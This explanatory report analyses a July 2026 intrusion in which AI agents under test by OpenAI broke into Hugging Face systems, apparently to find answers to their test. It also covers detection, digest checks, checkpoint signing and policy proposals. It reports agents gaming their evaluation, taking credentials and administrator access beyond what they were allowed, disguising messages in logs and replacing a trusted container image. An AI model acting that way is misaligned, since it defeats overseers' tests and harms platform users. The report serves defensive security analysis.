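In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for answers to their test. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test. Many teams take their models and datasets from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered them could have affected a team like the bank's without attacking it directly.

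Hugging Face published a short notice on 16 July and a detailed timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The daily totals appear in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026):

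| Date | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. At most about 12,700 of the 17,600 actions can therefore have taken place there. Most of the total failed, according to Fortune (2026).

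Hugging Face reconstructed all this partly from logs kept by the agents. While stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of these logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, then matched the commands in them with records from its own platform. The recovery was partly luck, since a more careful intruder could have erased the logs. The total covers only the actions that investigators could recover, so the real number may be higher.

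The logs were hard to understand because the agents had disguised their messages. noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets in them, and investigators found the rest after working out how to decode the messages. There was also too much material to read by hand, so Hugging Face first sent it to commercial language models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. A team that plans to analyse its logs this way should test its model in advance.

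### How the alarm arose

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the notice of 16 July, says that automated detection found the intrusion. A language model sorts the signals from the company's security tools, and a combination of those signals revealed the attack. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, however, several tools produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face did not connect them or raise their priority as it should have.

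Both accounts can be true if the connection came late. The agents were active from Saturday to Monday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The earlier alarms may have reached nobody over the weekend.

Part of the difficulty was that thousands of failed attempts surrounded the few that worked. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes Hugging Face's explanation that its staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. Each failure was minor, but the number in one weekend was significant, and an alarm on refusals per account might have gone off earlier. Because the agents used many identities, the bank would also want to track the total across all accounts.

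### What the agents could have changed

The agents gained write access to Hugging Face's source-code repositories and the ability to propose changes there. They also gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure that runs its services. According to OpenAI, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and confirmed that their accounts could write to the platform.

Hugging Face checked its own software most thoroughly. The container images and packages it publishes matched their expected digests, according to noze. This is strong evidence that nobody had replaced them, provided the agents could not have altered the list of expected digests. Hugging Face also had to review the source code to rule out a change made before the packages were built.

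The accounts of what happened to the source code are hard to reconcile. According to noze, the review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. But OpenAI's report, published in August, says that on 13 July the agents modified a private source repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposed change for others to review) and triggered the repository's automated checks. The pull request closed without a merge, release or deployment, and its branch no longer exists. The accounts agree only if the review was looking for changes that reached released software, which is how Dubach describes the finding.

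Someone who inspected only the current state of that repository would find nothing wrong, just as the bank would after its midnight swap, because the evidence is in the record of events.

Beginning on 9 July, the agents replaced a trusted container image in a package store in OpenAI's research environment with one of their own under the same name. Any test machine that requested the image by that name could have run the agents' version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

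The log of writes shows which artifact changed and when, but finding out who received the altered copy requires a log of reads. A machine that had pinned the image's digest would have rejected the altered copy.

### What "no evidence of tampering" establishes

In its notice, Hugging Face calls its own packages "verified clean" but is more cautious about the models, datasets and Spaces (small applications hosted on the site) that its users publish, saying it has found "no evidence of tampering" with them.

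How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to find tampering. If p is the chance of tampering before the search, and d is the chance that the search would have detected it, then after a search that finds nothing:

chance of tampering = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

Suppose p is 10%.

| Chance that the search would detect tampering | Remaining chance of tampering |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.1% |
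| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 9.1% |

A complete comparison of digests belongs in the first row, at least for a file that someone altered directly in storage. Hugging Face already stores the digests of large files, so it could find a file that no longer matched its digest.

A change made with a user's stolen credentials is much harder to find. The platform would record it as a new version by the owner, with a correct digest. Hugging Face could list the versions that the affected accounts uploaded during those days, but only the owners would know which ones they had made. In its notice, Hugging Face asks users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, which is the right advice here.

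There are good reasons to think p was low. The agents seem to have wanted answers to a test, and changing other people's models would not have helped them get any. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to the cloud service was a "dry run", which simulates an action without carrying it out. His remark does not cover changes to source code or uploads to the hub. The same search would be less reassuring if an intruder had wanted to plant a backdoor, because they would have had good reason to hide it.

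Other findings have similar limits. Hugging Face found no writes to its internal database "from the nodes it examined", in Dubach's words. Its systems blocked 84 attempts to reach stored credentials and cluster keys, but the agents still obtained one file with 136 keys. They also used some forged tokens that the systems accepted as genuine. Log entries made with such tokens can show a legitimate account's name, so a search for unfamiliar names would miss them.

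The detailed findings about Hugging Face come from the two companies involved. OpenAI asked the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and Hugging Face worked with outside specialists. Hugging Face's published timeline first stated that the five datasets contained the test's solutions, but the company later corrected it to state only that their names and files suggested a connection. Dubach reasonably counts such dated corrections in the companies' favour.

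### Signed checkpoints and the loss curve

Banerjee and Aarne want AI companies to protect their infrastructure with strict access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes to detect insider threats. Their main concern about stored weights is a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. The defence they consider most promising is for the company to sign each checkpoint and verify its origin at every later stage of development.

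In the bank's example, the training job would sign step 12,000 when saving it, and the next job would reject Saturday's replacement. But whoever wrote the replacement was using the training service's credentials. If those credentials also gave access to the signing key, the replacement could carry a valid signature. The bank should therefore give the key only to a running job, not to everyone who can log in as the training service.

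Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude damage to the weights, because it is easy to see. An attacker who deletes weights by setting them to zero leaves an unusual number of zeros. One who adds random noise raises the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Developers record this loss on a fixed set of validation text whenever they save a checkpoint. The loss normally falls over time, so a sudden rise stands out.

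In a hypothetical example, the bank's log shows a loss of 2.41 at step 10,000, 2.38 at step 11,000 and 2.36 at step 12,000. If the stored copy of step 12,000 now gives 2.97, something has damaged it. The loss can also rise during normal training, so the curve alone may mislead. It is safer to measure the same checkpoint when the job saves it and again when another program loads it, because the two losses should be almost identical.

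This test detects sabotage, but a careful edit like PoisonGPT's would barely change the loss, just as it barely changed the benchmark score. A digest or signature would reveal both kinds of change, so checking the loss is most useful when someone damaged the model before the job signed it.

Banerjee and Aarne rank insiders as moderately likely attackers, behind foreign states. They leave out attacks that slow AI development by adding bugs to the training infrastructure, although they call such attacks quite plausible. The alleged tampering at ByteDance resembled one, but the motive ByteDance gave was a grievance about resources, not competition between countries.

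They also list misaligned AI agents, meaning systems with aims their developers did not intend, which might tamper with the training of their successors. They judged that current models probably could not do this. The agents in July obtained administrator access inside OpenAI's research environment, although they were not trying to alter a successor. Access controls and logs therefore have to cover a company's own agents as well as its staff.

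Because Banerjee and Aarne doubt that companies will pay for all this themselves, they propose four measures for the US government:

- exercises in which intelligence agencies' teams test AI companies' infrastructure and private firms try to poison their models
- voluntary security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology
- a centre where AI developers and security agencies exchange information about threats
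- public research programmes on detecting altered models, securing infrastructure and controlling AI systems

The July incident supports the case for exchanging information. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July without knowing whose they were. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. OpenAI did not find Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had left behind until 20 July, after an alarm of its own. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and reported that it had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.
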